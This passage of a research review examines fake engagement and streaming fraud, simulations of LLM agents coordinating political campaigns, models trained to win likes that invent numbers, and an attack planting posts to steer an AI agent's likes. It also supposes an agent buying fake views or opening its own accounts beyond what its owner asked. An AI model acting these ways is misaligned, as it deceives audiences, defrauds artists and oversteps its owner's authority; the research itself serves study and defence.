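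Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026, and on 6 October a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. Cooke (2026) reports in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* that prosecutors had wanted a sentence closer to four years. Smith's lawyers argued that the scheme hadn't really affected any artists. The formula above shows why this is wrong, although each musician lost so little that few would have noticed.

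It is less clear how much Smith made. In February 2024 he boasted of over 4 billion plays and $12 million since 2019. The indictment alleged more than $10 million. *North Carolina Man Pleads Guilty in $8 Million AI Streaming Fraud Case* (Curcio, 2026) reports that he agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64 in his plea agreement. Cooke calls this the first conviction of a streaming fraudster in the United States. An industry group, the Music Fights Fraud Alliance, told the court that people commit this fraud partly because they see little legal risk. That perception has some basis, since the scheme lasted seven years before the first conviction.

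### How much streaming fraud uses AI songs

The French music service Deezer has software that recognises fully AI-generated tracks. Deezer (2026) reported receiving about 60,000 of them a day in January 2026, or 39% of all new music. Belfiore (2026) reported in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* that they first passed half of daily uploads that summer. By October the number was nearly 90,000 a day, and the share exceeded half on peak days, according to Wendel (2026) in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*.

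These tracks get only 1% to 3% of plays on Deezer. The company judged up to 85% of those plays fraudulent in 2025, depending on the month, compared with 8% of plays across its whole catalogue. It pays no royalties on plays it identifies as fraudulent.

Deezer's figures imply that most streaming fraud does not use AI songs. AI tracks received at most 3% of all plays, and at most 85% of those were fraudulent. Fraudulent plays of AI tracks were therefore at most about 2.6% of all plays, less than a third of the 8% that were fraudulent. The other fraudulent plays went to music that Deezer's software had not identified as fully AI-generated. AI songs are an easy way to get a large catalogue, but evidently many people pay for fake plays of songs they made themselves.

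Outsiders can't verify which plays were fraudulent, and Deezer benefits from concern about fraud because it sells its detection software. Other services may also differ, because Deezer leaves AI tracks out of its recommendations. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one AI track in their playlists. This suggests that some AI music finds real listeners, although a single track was enough for a person to be counted.

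In July, Deezer announced that it would delete tracks linked to fraud and tracks that nobody had played for months. This policy makes a huge catalogue a little more expensive to keep, since an operator would have to play every song now and then.

### When a fake listener pays for itself

Smith's emails and the Cambridge prices allow a rough break-even calculation. Over one month, the average profit per account is

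profit = s × n × (p / 1,000) × (1 − f) − c

Here s is the survival rate, the share of accounts that last the month and get paid, n is the number of plays each surviving account makes, p is the payout per thousand plays, f is the share of income that goes to partners such as the supplier of the songs, and c is the cost of an account. For simplicity, this assumes that the other accounts earn nothing.

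At 636 plays a day, the number of plays in 30 days (n) is 19,080. Smith claimed $12 million from 4 billion plays, which works out to $3 per thousand plays (p). In June 2019 the head of the AI company and a music promoter were each getting 10% of the proceeds, so their combined share (f) was 0.2.

The cost c can be estimated from Smith's spending on accounts. Roughly 3,400 accounts playing nonstop would produce four billion plays in about five years. From about 2020 to 2023, Smith put $1.3 million into debit cards to pay for accounts, mostly on discounted family subscriptions. That is about $27,000 a month, or $8 a month for each of the 3,400 accounts. Adding $1.24 for a phone code, at the worse of the two success rates, brings c to $9.24.

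A surviving account then earns 19.08 × $3 × 0.8, or $45.79. The operation breaks even when s is 9.24/45.79, or about 20%. Smith would still have covered these costs if the services had shut about four out of five accounts before those accounts earned anything.

| Input | Value | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phone code | $1.24 | None |
| Subscription | $8 a month | None |
| Payout per thousand plays | $3 | None |
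| Partners' share | 20% | Song generators could remove most of it |
| Plays per account | 19,080 a month | Agents could imitate human habits, but with fewer plays |
| Survival rate | 20% to break even | Agents might raise the actual rate |

The true break-even survival rate was higher, because the calculation leaves out the cost of renting computers and paying people to register accounts, a job agents could do. The calculation may also overstate the payout. If Smith earned only the $8.09 million he agreed to forfeit, p falls to about $2 and the break-even rate rises to 30%. Free songs would lower the original break-even rate from 20% to 16%, so AI songs probably helped Smith mainly by making his accounts and releases last longer, which the formula counts under s.

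Agents might help fake accounts survive longer by making them behave like real listeners, but keeping realistic hours limits what each account earns. An account that listens for two hours a day plays about 53 songs and brings in less than $4 a month after the partners' share, so it loses money even if the service never catches it. To cover its monthly cost of $9.24, it has to play about 128 songs a day, or nearly five hours of music. This result depends heavily on the subscription estimate. If Smith's payments covered 10,000 accounts, the most he had at any time, each cost about $2.70 a month and a little over two hours a day would be enough.

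An agent would also lose money if choosing each track cost more than the 0.3 cents a play earns, so scripts would probably still generate most of the plays.

The scheme is profitable only because all subscribers' money goes into one pool. If a service instead gave each subscriber's fee to the musicians that subscriber played, an account could never generate more in royalties than its own fee, however long it played. People could still buy fake plays to get into the charts, but nobody could profit from the royalties as Smith did.

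### Engagement that finds victims

A fraudster who takes money directly from people needs far less engagement. Meta removed a network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that filled Facebook Groups with AI-made images, celebrity pictures and emotional posts about religion or politics. When someone reacted, the operators told them they had won a prize, moved the conversation off Facebook, and asked for personal details and then for a fee in gift cards. Most targets were in the United States, and Meta linked the core of the network to people in Nigeria.

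The posts drew attention and also filtered the audience, since people who respond to an obviously artificial picture may be more likely to believe in the prize. Many other people took the posts for ordinary junk and didn't report them. The operators put coded strings in their posts, apparently to track which posts worked, as advertisers do. Meta also found that a few devices controlled a very large number of the accounts.

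Meta gives no figure for the network's earnings. Suppose each victim buys $100 of gift cards. One victim would then bring in as much as about 33,000 plays at Smith's rate. If all 500,000 accounts and Pages had needed a phone code at 8 cents, the codes would have cost $40,000. Covering that would have taken 400 victims, or one for every 1,250 accounts and Pages.

Agents should therefore help this kind of fraud more than streaming fraud. Writing to everyone who comments takes a lot of work, and the income from one victim would pay for a great many messages from a language model. But Meta's investigators found that AI had not automated scams from start to finish. Operators still struggled to set up convincing businesses that could receive payments and to launder the proceeds.

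Some scammers spread their posts without any fake engagement. Meta disabled about 5,000 Instagram accounts, run mainly from Uganda, that posed as charities and animal rescuers and collected donations through links in their profiles. They posted distressing videos that spread because real people reacted to them, so a search for fake likes would not have found the accounts.

### The American rule against fake influence

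In August 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, adopted a rule on reviews and testimonials that also covers what it calls fake indicators of social media influence. These include followers, likes, views, plays, shares and comments from bots, hijacked accounts or accounts belonging to no real person. Since 21 October 2024, the rule has banned selling them to people who could use them to misrepresent their influence for a commercial purpose, and buying them for that purpose. The bans apply only to sellers and buyers who knew, or should have known, that the indicators were fake. The maximum penalty was $51,744 per violation when the rule took effect.

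In 2019, before the new rule, the FTC settled with the owner of Devumi, a company that sold fake followers and views, for $2.5 million, and suspended all but $250,000 of it. The rule makes financial penalties easier to obtain, because the FTC no longer has to prove in each case that selling fake followers is deceptive. In December 2025 the FTC warned ten companies that they might be breaking the rule, but the warnings concerned customer reviews rather than followers or likes.

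The rule has gaps. It probably doesn't cover the vendors in the Cambridge index, because they sell phone codes, which are not themselves signs of influence. Britain addressed that part of the market in April 2025 with a law against SIM farms. The rule also requires a commercial purpose, which seems to exclude someone who fakes support for a political cause and has nothing to sell. Smith's scheme fits the rule badly too, since he wanted royalties and had no interest in looking popular. Prosecutors used wire fraud law instead.

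AI agents make the knowledge requirement harder to apply. If a shop owner asks an agent to get as many views as possible and the agent buys 10,000 from a vendor, the owner may not have known they were fake. The case would then depend on whether the owner should have known, perhaps because the bill listed them or the agent had bought fake views before. If the agent instead opens its own accounts and uses them to watch the shop's videos, nobody has sold any views, and a court would have to decide whether the owner had procured them.

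## Simulations of AI agents seeking reach on social media

People made the decisions in the campaigns and frauds described so far, so those cases can't show what AI agents would do with the same goal. Researchers have begun to test this on simulated platforms, where language models play both the manipulators and their audience. Unlike investigators of real campaigns, these researchers have a full record of every instruction, every post and who saw it, but the audience they study contains no people.

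### Ten campaign agents among forty users

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a small version of X with 50 accounts. Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B wrote for all of them. Ten were campaign agents instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a new hashtag as widely as possible. The other 40 were organic accounts with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 American election, half of them sympathetic to the campaign's views and half opposed. In each of 50 rounds, every account received a feed and could post, comment, re-share, follow or stay silent.

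Orlando and colleagues varied what the campaign agents knew about each other in three conditions, and ran each condition three times. In the first, the agents had the same goal but didn't know who else was working towards it. In the second, their instructions also named their nine teammates. In the third, they knew their teammates and held a private discussion every five rounds, in which they reviewed their results and each proposed three ideas. A separate agent then combined the proposals into a ranked list of five strategies for the team.

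| Average over three runs | Shared goal | Known teammates | Group deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign agents' re-shares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Campaign agents' comments that went to teammates | 48% | 63% | 65% |
| Possible links between campaign agents that existed | 74% | 89% | 89% |
| Clustering among campaign agents (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Overlap in the posts campaign agents re-shared (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
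| Original posts with the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Re-shares with the hashtag | 40% | 44% | 47% |
| Organic re-shares per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

Clustering measures how often two accounts that both interact with a third also interact with each other. Agents that only knew who their teammates were did as well as agents that deliberated, both on clustering and on the share of possible links that formed. Orlando and colleagues concluded that giving agents a list of teammates can produce nearly as much coordination as having them plan together.

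That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because those two measures had little room left to rise. Ten agents can form only 90 one-way links, and they had already formed about 80 once they knew their teammates. The researchers acknowledge that such a small group could hide differences between the conditions. The measures with more room to rise show a larger gap between the conditions. Knowing the teammates produced about 60% of deliberation's gain in organic re-shares and about 40% of its gain in original posts with the hashtag.

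The hashtag figures are also uncertain. The share of original posts with the hashtag rose 12 percentage points from the first condition to the third, but its standard deviation across the three runs of the first condition was 19 points. The figures also seem to count everyone's posts, so campaign agents may have caused part of the rise by using their own hashtag more.

In the first condition, agents chose a teammate for 82% of their re-shares, even though they didn't know who their teammates were. Choosing accounts at random would have produced a rate of 18% (9 in 49). The agents presumably favored teammates because hardly anyone else was posting material that served their goal. An operator might therefore be able to create a ring of accounts that boost each other just by giving them all the same goal.

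The further rise to 96% is harder to interpret. Orlando and colleagues write that no condition gave the agents explicit guidelines for coordinating, but they describe the second condition in the appendix as adding "explicit instructions for coordination" to the names. The agents may therefore have been following instructions in some of the teamwork that looks spontaneous.

The agents' explanations sound like those of human campaigners. One agent justified a re-share by noting that several teammates had already engaged with the post and that another re-share could widen its audience. The deliberating teams settled on boosting successful posts, keeping to one message, replying to receptive outsiders, promoting one another and repeating key phrases. Human campaigns use the same tactics, and Llama's training data probably includes many descriptions of them, so the agents may have reproduced these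 strategies rather than discovered them.

More than 80% of the sympathetic organic accounts that adopted the hashtag did so after seeing about ten campaign posts or fewer. Opponents needed to see considerably more. Better coordination increased the campaign's re-shares, but it did not make the audience more varied and hardly changed the number of comments per post.

*USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) reports that the researchers later repeated the simulation with 500 agents and got consistent results. Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, told Ballon that automated campaigns of this kind are "already technically possible". The simulation supports that claim for writing and re-sharing posts. Such a campaign's reach on a real platform would depend on the ranking system, which the simulation mostly left out.

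### A feed with almost nothing to game

Each simulated account received up to 100 recommended posts per round. Half came from accounts it followed, and the software drew the other half at random from everyone else. Orlando and colleagues don't describe any step that ranks a post higher because people liked or re-shared it. A re-share could presumably still show a post to the re-sharer's followers. But the main benefit of fake engagement on X or TikTok is getting a post recommended to strangers, and re-shares from teammates could not make the software do that.

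The simulated campaign also faced little competition for space in the feed. If each of the 50 accounts wrote an original post in half of the rounds, they would produce 25 new posts a round, and a feed of 100 could show them all. On a real platform, millions of posts compete for a few dozen places, so a post that gains a place displaces another.

The agents also did not fully control when they acted. A random-number generator with a threshold of 0.5 determined whether actions such as posting and re-sharing took place, and the model supplied the content. The simulation therefore can't show whether agents would learn to post in the sudden bursts that put a phrase on a trending list.

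The study is best read as a test of whether agents coordinate, not whether they can manipulate a ranking. The agents' re-shares could still help manipulate a real trending list or feed, which would count them. *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan, 2026) left out ranking more completely, because its software sent every post to all of its author's followers. In its simulations, a few well-placed manipulators could considerably increase polarisation, but manipulators on a real platform would first have to get their posts shown.

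### Training a model to win likes

An agent can also gain reach by learning what its audience likes. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to match simulated readers' preferences when writing posts about news articles. They ran parallel experiments with sales pitches and election speeches. The paper is in the 2026 programme of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

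In each comparison, 20 simulated readers saw two posts about the same article and chose which one to "like". GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, played all the readers. In the main experiment, each reader had a short biography of a film character, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two posts, each preceded by its reasoning. Training makes the majority's choice and the reasoning behind it more probable, and discards the loser. The second method, text feedback, also uses the readers' written opinions of the two posts, which the model learns to predict. A vote shows only which post won, while an opinion may show which part of it appealed. Training with text feedback minimises

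loss = −log P(winning post | article) − λ × Σ log P(reader's opinion | article, both posts)

The sum runs over the 20 readers, and λ sets how much their opinions matter. El and Zou set λ to 1. Rejection fine-tuning uses only the first term.

The paper's best-known result is that a 7.5% boost in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Both figures describe Qwen after text feedback, but the first is a gain in percentage points and the second is a relative increase. The trained model's posts won 57.5% of comparisons with the untrained model's, 7.5 percentage points better than a tie. The share of posts with disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 to 49 posts in a test set of 1,024. The two gains are therefore 7.5 and 3.1 percentage points, or 15% and 189% in relative terms.

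"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here. GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, checked whether each post contained a number or other quantitative claim that was not in the article. In one example, an article about a bombing in Quetta gave a death toll of at least 78, and the trained model wrote that 80 had died. This is an error, but a milder one than most people would expect "disinformation" to mean. The check also misses false claims that contain no numbers.

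El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The table shows the share of posts with unsupported numbers for both audiences.

| Model | Readers | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Film characters | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Llama | Film characters | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
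| Qwen | Demographic profiles | 2.70% | 2.38% | 4.79% |
| Llama | Demographic profiles | 5.86% | 4.39% | 5.66% |

The trained models got more likes than the untrained ones in all eight cases, but unsupported numbers became more common in only three. Llama made up fewer numbers after every kind of training and still got more likes.

The untrained column shows roughly how much the figures vary by chance. An untrained model has not learned from either audience, so its rate should be the same for both, yet the two measurements differ by one point for Qwen and nearly two for Llama. Qwen's rise after text feedback is larger than that and appears with both audiences, so it is probably real. Most of the other changes are too small to be sure about. The human check on GPT-4o's judgements doesn't remove this uncertainty. People agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of 20 posts, but an error rate of one in ten would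 be higher than any rate in the table.

### What the instruction to stay truthful achieved

El and Zou told the models to write posts that would get the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts". Both trained and untrained models received this instruction in every experiment, so nobody knows how much fabrication it prevented. Qwen still made up more numbers as training went on.

The training design explains why. The readers saw the two posts but not the article, so they could not recognise an invented number. If they preferred the post with the invented number, training reinforced it, and nothing rewarded the model for obeying the instruction. Real readers sometimes know the facts or look them up, and El and Zou suggest that such readers' disapproval might reduce the effect.

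This resembles the case of the shoe company whose owner asks for views without saying how to get them. El and Zou also asked for honesty, but Qwen's posts still became less honest. No model opened extra accounts or faked likes, but the experiment gave them no way to.

The evidence that these gains carry over to people comes from a different task, writing sales pitches. Participants preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the 55.9% among simulated customers. This is encouraging for the use of simulated readers, but the choices weren't independent, because they all came from 38 people judging 49 pairs of pitches. El and Zou did not test the social media posts on people.

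The gains were less consistent when El and Zou trained GPT-4o mini to write the posts. Its win rate changed by between −1.0 and +3.2 points, depending on the method and the readers. The same model also simulated the readers, so it may already have been writing posts they favored. OpenAI's training service rejected the election version of this experiment as unsafe but accepted the version that trained the model to win likes.

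### One account or four, at equal exposure

Orlando and colleagues' better-coordinated teams got more re-shares. But re-shares also show a campaign's posts to more accounts, so it is unclear whether several voices persuade better than one or are simply seen more often. Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, separated persuasion from exposure by holding exposure constant.

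Each of their 448 trials had 12 organic agents debating a question of platform policy, such as whether to label AI content, over six rounds. In one condition, a single hostile account argued for one side. In another, four hostile accounts made the same argument in their own words. Either way, from the second round on, each organic agent saw one hostile post and four ordinary ones per round, for a total of 60 hostile post views per trial. The researchers fixed their hypothesis and analysis in advance and used seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

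Each agent's position was recorded on a scale from −3 to +3. With the four smaller models, four accounts moved the organic agents 0.057 further than one account did (95% confidence interval −0.009 to 0.125). With the three larger models, four accounts moved them less than one did, a difference of −0.040 (interval −0.113 to 0.035). Neither difference is reliable, and any general advantage from using four accounts instead of one is unlikely to be bigger than about an eighth of a point.

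Usman and Williamson's statistics are more reliable than those of Orlando and colleagues. Agents in the same trial influence each other, so Usman and Williamson compared whole trials. Orlando and colleagues tested some of their results by treating every pair of agents as a separate observation, although all the pairs came from three runs per condition. The very small p-values from those tests therefore overstate the certainty of the results.

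The forecast in *Science* that AI swarms will manufacture consensus includes the idea that the same argument persuades better when it seems to come from several independent people. The null result counts against this idea, but the organic agents never saw two hostile posts side by side. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) measured how likely an agent is to adopt a claim as more of its peers endorse it. The probability followed an S-shaped curve, staying low until the endorsements reached a threshold and then climbing steeply. The threshold depends on how plausible the claim is, how reliable the source seems and the agent's own disposition. One hostile post in a feed of five may be below that threshold.

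Equal exposure also removes the main reason to run many accounts, which is to get a post shown more. Usman and Williamson acknowledge that real campaigns can gain reach, vary their arguments and target particular groups. If their result holds more widely, fake accounts are useful mainly because they affect the ranking. A platform could then remove most of their value by keeping them from raising a post's rank, even if it never found them.

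Unlike the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, this one had a feed that ranked posts by likes. Agents that saw this feed wrote slightly more similar posts than agents that saw only the topic, with an increase of about 0.01 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. But the comparison group saw no posts by others, so the agents may have converged because they read each other's posts, regardless of the ranking. The researchers placed the hostile posts in the feed themselves, so no hostile account tried to climb the ranking.

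### Steering a feed through an agent's likes

In *The Like Trap*, by contrast, planted posts have to get past a ranking formula. The target is an AI agent that browses and likes posts on behalf of the person who owns the account. Xing, He and Li (2026), in *The Like Trap*, gave this agent a feed that scores each post by

score = S × (1 + L)

S is the similarity between the post and the user's profile, and L is the post's average similarity to the last five posts the agent liked. Software measures both by comparing the meaning of the texts.

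Suppose an ordinary post has an S of 0.80 and a planted one 0.72. Before the agent has liked anything, L is zero for both, so the ordinary post ranks higher. If the agent then likes a few other planted posts with similar content, L might rise to 0.95 for the planted post and 0.70 for the ordinary one. The planted post then moves ahead, with a score of 1.40 against 1.36. If the agent likes that post too, posts even further from the user's real interests can follow.

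Xing and colleagues planted 200 posts among 2,000 ordinary ones, ranging from close to the user's interests to fairly distant. They ran 400 rounds for each of 50 user profiles, showing the agent ten posts per round. Across six models, the most distant group of planted posts first filled half the feed after an average of 179 to 247 rounds. Between 48 and 68 of the planted posts became candidates for the feed even though they were not similar enough to the profile to qualify on that basis alone, and the agents liked 32 to 57 of those.

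GPT-5.4 nano and DeepSeek V4 Pro liked the planted posts about as often as ordinary posts, which was enough to start the feedback. When Xing and colleagues gave past likes more weight in the formula, the more distant posts arrived sooner, which supports their explanation. They saw a similar pattern with an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant already in use, though the agent kept no memory between rounds.

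The simulated feed made the attack easier than it would be on a large platform. Planted posts made up 9% of the available posts, and the formula ignored popularity, freshness and other users. Posts left the feed once the agent liked them, and no new ones arrived. An agent that sees 4,000 posts and likes about 10% of them removes roughly 400, four times the number of candidates the software considered in each round. Some planted posts may therefore have risen because the best ordinary posts had run out. X's formula draws on far more than textual similarity, so a few likes would probably shift its feed less.

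The attack would still be a problem for a platform because the likes come from real people's accounts, so removing fake accounts would not remove them. Twitter similarly could not easily deal with the compromised accounts of ordinary Turkish users. Xing and colleagues simulated one user at a time, so they could not test whether an agent's likes would also spread planted posts to other people's feeds.

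### Agents are easier to sway than people

All these audiences consist of language models, so it matters whether models respond to social pressure as people do. *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion* (Hitz, Feng and colleagues, 2025) compared the two by giving five language models choices similar to those people had faced in two earlier experiments. In those experiments, people decided whether to support an energy policy or whether to switch to a messaging app, knowing how many others had done so.

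The models generally needed fewer examples of other people's choices than humans did before making the same choice, according to Век's *Как ИИ-агенты могут влиять на распространение идей в социальных сетях* (2026), a Russian news report on the study. The human data covered 277 people for the energy policy and 284 for the app. Hitz and colleagues then simulated how a behaviour would spread through 18 real friendship networks of American teenagers as agents replaced some of the people. Across 155,520 simulations, the behaviour spread more widely when there were more agents. The journal *npj Complexity* published the study on 6 November 2026.

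A small difference in thresholds can have a large effect. Suppose people stand in a circle, each connected to the two nearest people on either side, and two people next to each other have already adopted a new app. The next person along is connected to both. If people switch when two of their four contacts have, that person switches, then the next, until everyone has the app. If they need three contacts, nobody else switches. A simulated audience that is slightly too easy to sway can therefore turn a failed campaign into a complete success.

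This makes the rapid uptake of the hashtag in Orlando and colleagues' simulation poor evidence about voters, though it may well be decent evidence about other AI agents. A language model is the actual audience on Moltbook, a social network built for AI agents, or wherever agents manage accounts for their owners. In those settings, the greater susceptibility is a feature of the platform rather than an error in the simulation.

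Other experiments found similar results. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Menczer (2026) had one model try to radicalize another that was playing a human character. It succeeded, especially when the first model reinforced something the character already believed. Banerjee and Moghaddas found that a consensus among agents is far harder to remove than to establish. In the experiments on people, by contrast, other readers often corrected false down-votes, and the best songs in the Music Lab eventually recovered from false rankings.

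In the sales experiment, simulated readers predicted fairly well which of two texts people would prefer. But when Hitz and colleagues tested the influence of other people's choices, the models differed from people. Fake engagement works largely through that influence, so simulated audiences may be least reliable for predicting how people respond to it, which is what matters most here.

Giving each agent its own biography doesn't fully stop the agents from behaving alike. Schneider, Tian and Rizoiu (2025) warn in *Learning to Make Friends* that poorly specified characters often write more alike than real users do. If 40 simulated people share one model's habits and their reactions have a correlation of 0.3 (an invented figure), they provide about as much information as three independent people. Rerunning the simulation doesn't help, because the same model still plays everyone.

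### Small models and small crowds

Results from 12 or 50 agents don't simply scale up to a platform. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found that interaction between models can magnify their individual biases, create new ones or overturn their preferences, and that these effects vary nonlinearly with group size. City St George's, the London university where one of the researchers works, notes that most safety tests examine a single agent and that group tests use one fixed size. The 500-agent run by Orlando and colleagues is therefore useful, but it is still far smaller than a platform where millions of people ignore most of what they see.

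ScienceAlert's *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* describes an experiment in which more capable models generally kept a consensus in larger groups. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept a consensus among 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. Llama 3.3 and the 8-billion-parameter models that El and Zou trained are well behind the models available in late 2026, so the simulations that used them probably understate how well current agents could coordinate. But current models might refuse such work more often, which these simulations don't test.

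Larger groups of agents produce more text than people can read, so researchers often have another model judge the results. Usman and Williamson had trouble with this method in an early trial on misinformation. A keyword search found no organic agent repeating a false claim, although some posts closely paraphrased it. Two language models then judged whether the agents endorsed or rejected the claim, but they agreed on only 43.6% of the labels. Usman and Williamson dropped the comparison. Claims about the content of thousands of simulated posts need human checking, preferably on more than 20 posts.

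Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues tested defences such as changing who sees which posts, and found that these reduced the manipulators' effect but generally did not eliminate it. Orlando and colleagues' simulation had no such defences, and its campaign agents did not have to pass phone verification, pay for accounts or replace any that a moderator had removed. Ten accounts that send 96% of their re-shares to each other would look suspicious on a real platform, and an agent that knew this might have behaved differently. The simulation shows that agents will boost each other when nothing discourages it, but it does not show whether they can do so without losing their accounts, which an operator would need to know.

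A harder test is possible now that X has published its weights and outsiders can run parts of its code. Researchers could let agents compete for a limited number of places in a feed that uses X's real formula, remove accounts that behave suspiciously, and have people read the posts that get through.

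## Tests of AI-written content against search engines and AI assistants

Most of the simulated social networks had no real ranking for agents to climb. Web search researchers have for years run a harder test, a contest in which authors keep rewriting a document to rank first under a formula they cannot see. These contests are practical because a search ranker needs only a query and some documents and can run on one computer. Language models now compete as authors. In AI assistants, a language model also does part of the ranking, so people who want attention have begun to tailor their writing to it.

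### How a ranking contest works

The first authors were students. In the contests described in *Ranking-Incentivized Quality Preserving Content Modification* (2020), they earned bonus marks for texts of up to 150 words that ranked well for an assigned query. By the time of *Competitive Retrieval* (2024), the organisers were encouraging some students to use generative AI. Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025), in *CSP*, then replaced the students with language models. A game has four or five authors and one query:

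1. All the authors receive the same starting document.
2. Each author rewrites it without seeing what the others are about to submit.
3. The ranking function scores the new versions and puts them in order.
4. The authors see the order and one another's texts, but not the scores or the formula. They then go back to step 2.

In many of these contests the score is

score = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

A neural network turns the query and the document into two lists of numbers, q and d, each representing a direction in space. Texts with similar meanings have similar directions, and the score is 1 when the directions are the same. Links and the website's reputation don't affect the score, so a contest measures only how much an author can raise it by changing the text.

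### Models against students

In *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models*, Bardas, Mordo and colleagues (2025) entered OpenAI's GPT-4o in contests against students who did not know they were facing a machine. The contests used 15 queries, and each game had two or three students, one model, and one or two documents that never changed. The model received recent rankings as hints, either as pairs of documents or as whole lists.

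The measure was the change in rank divided by the largest possible change. A document that rises from fourth to second gains two of three possible places and scores 0.67. With pairs, the model averaged 0.098 and the students in the same games averaged 0.029. With lists, the model averaged 0.05 and the students −0.013. These gaps are small, and the paper does not mark them as statistically significant.

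The model did much better when Bardas and colleagues replayed a round from earlier contests and replaced one student's text with the model's version, scoring between 0.24 and 0.35 while the students averaged about −0.1. The live games are the fairer comparison, because the students in the replayed round had written their texts for a different contest and could not respond to the model.

Bardas and colleagues did not report how often the model took first place, so its win rate against humans cannot be compared with win rates from contests between models. Human judges rated 80% of the model's documents in the live games as relevant to the query, compared with about 65% of the students'. Quality results varied with the prompt. When the prompt used lists, 91% of the model's texts were acceptable, compared with 73% of the students', but when it used pairs, the students did better, by 93% to 82%.

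### Models against models

Mordo and colleagues compared an earlier contest among students with contests among four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each with a different persona. The best student in each game won 2.62 times an equal share of the rounds, or about 4.6 of the seven. The best copy of Llama won 1.4 times an equal share, or about 10.5 of 30 rounds. If the winner of each round were chosen at random, the most successful of four authors would win about 1.8 times an equal share over seven rounds and 1.4 times over 30. Some students were therefore better at the task than others, while the best copy of Llama won about as often as chance would predict.

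Texts grew more alike in all these contests because losing authors borrowed from the winner, as game theory predicts. The models' texts were more similar than the students'. Outright copying was still rare after seven rounds. On average, 3.8 of the four student texts were unique, compared with 3.75 or 3.6 of the four model texts, depending on the prompt. Google's Gemma 2 copied far more, and only about half its texts were still unique by the end of games with five authors. One model played every author, which probably exaggerates the loss of variety.

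The models' winning texts did better on quality than the students' but were slightly less relevant. On average, 2.3 to 2.7 out of three judges accepted the quality of the models' texts, compared with 2.05 to 2.15 for the students' (rescaled from a panel of five). When the researchers told the models not to copy, more texts stayed unique, but quality and relevance were lower in most rounds, which suggests that some of the copying had spread good material.

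Training can give one model a lasting advantage. In *RLRF*, Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) ran contests on 450 queries among untrained copies of a model and kept the top and bottom documents from each round. Without using scores or the ranking formula as training data, they then trained the model to be more likely to write texts like the top documents and less likely to write texts like the bottom ones.

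The best result came from a small model by the French company Mistral, which had been the weakest of four before training. After training, it took first place in 60% of rounds against untrained rivals built on other models. An equal share would have been 20%, and the best rival got 11%. It won 75% of rounds against untrained copies of itself. Trained versions of Gemma and Qwen won about a third of rounds against rivals built on a mix of models, while the trained Llama only tied with its best rival at 24%. The researchers tried more training methods on Mistral's model than on the others, so its 60% is the best of several attempts.

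Much of the advantage depended on the ranker. The agent with the 60% win rate won only 27% to 29% of the time on rankers it had not trained on. An agent trained on a different ranker kept more of its advantage, winning 44% to 58% of the time on unfamiliar ones. A search company could therefore reduce the benefit by changing its formula, but might not eliminate it.

The researchers also checked whether the agents' texts stayed faithful to the starting document. In the first four rounds, the document supported more than half of the sentences in those texts. That is a fairly weak standard for a shop or a news site, since nearly half the sentences could be unsupported. The trained agent was usually more faithful than its untrained rivals, so its wins did not come simply from making more things up.

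### How an assistant chooses what to cite

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant which blender to buy. The assistant writes one or more search queries and sends them to a search engine or a shop. It gets back perhaps ten results, each with a title, an address, a short summary and sometimes the full text. The language model reads them and picks the ones that best answer the question. It may search again before writing a reply that recommends some products and cites some pages.

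The first step can use links, sales and other signals that a seller does not fully control. In the last step, the model works mainly from the text it is given, much of which comes from people who want to be recommended. A seller's argument for a blender and an independent test of it both reach the model as text, and it has to weigh them by their wording and apparent source. Search engines had a similar weakness before PageRank.

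*GEO: Generative Engine Optimization* (2024), by Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues, named the practice of writing for this step. It found that adding statistics, quotations or citations to a page could make it considerably more visible in generated answers. Such edits can be honest, and a page with a real statistic may well deserve to be cited. But a model may favor a page that appears to offer evidence, whether or not the evidence is sound.

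Manipulation doesn't require false statements either. *SafeGEO* (2026), a study of recommendation agents, lists omitting a product's limitations as one way sellers can raise its rank without changing the product.

### How far rewriting moves a product

Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-Bench*, compared 15 methods of promoting an item, using the same 729 targets and the same ranking instructions for almost every method. Four language models did the ranking: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini. The gain from an edit is

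gain = (rank before − rank after) / (L − 1)

where L is the number of items in the list. Moving from last to first scores 1. In a list of ten, each place is worth about 0.11.

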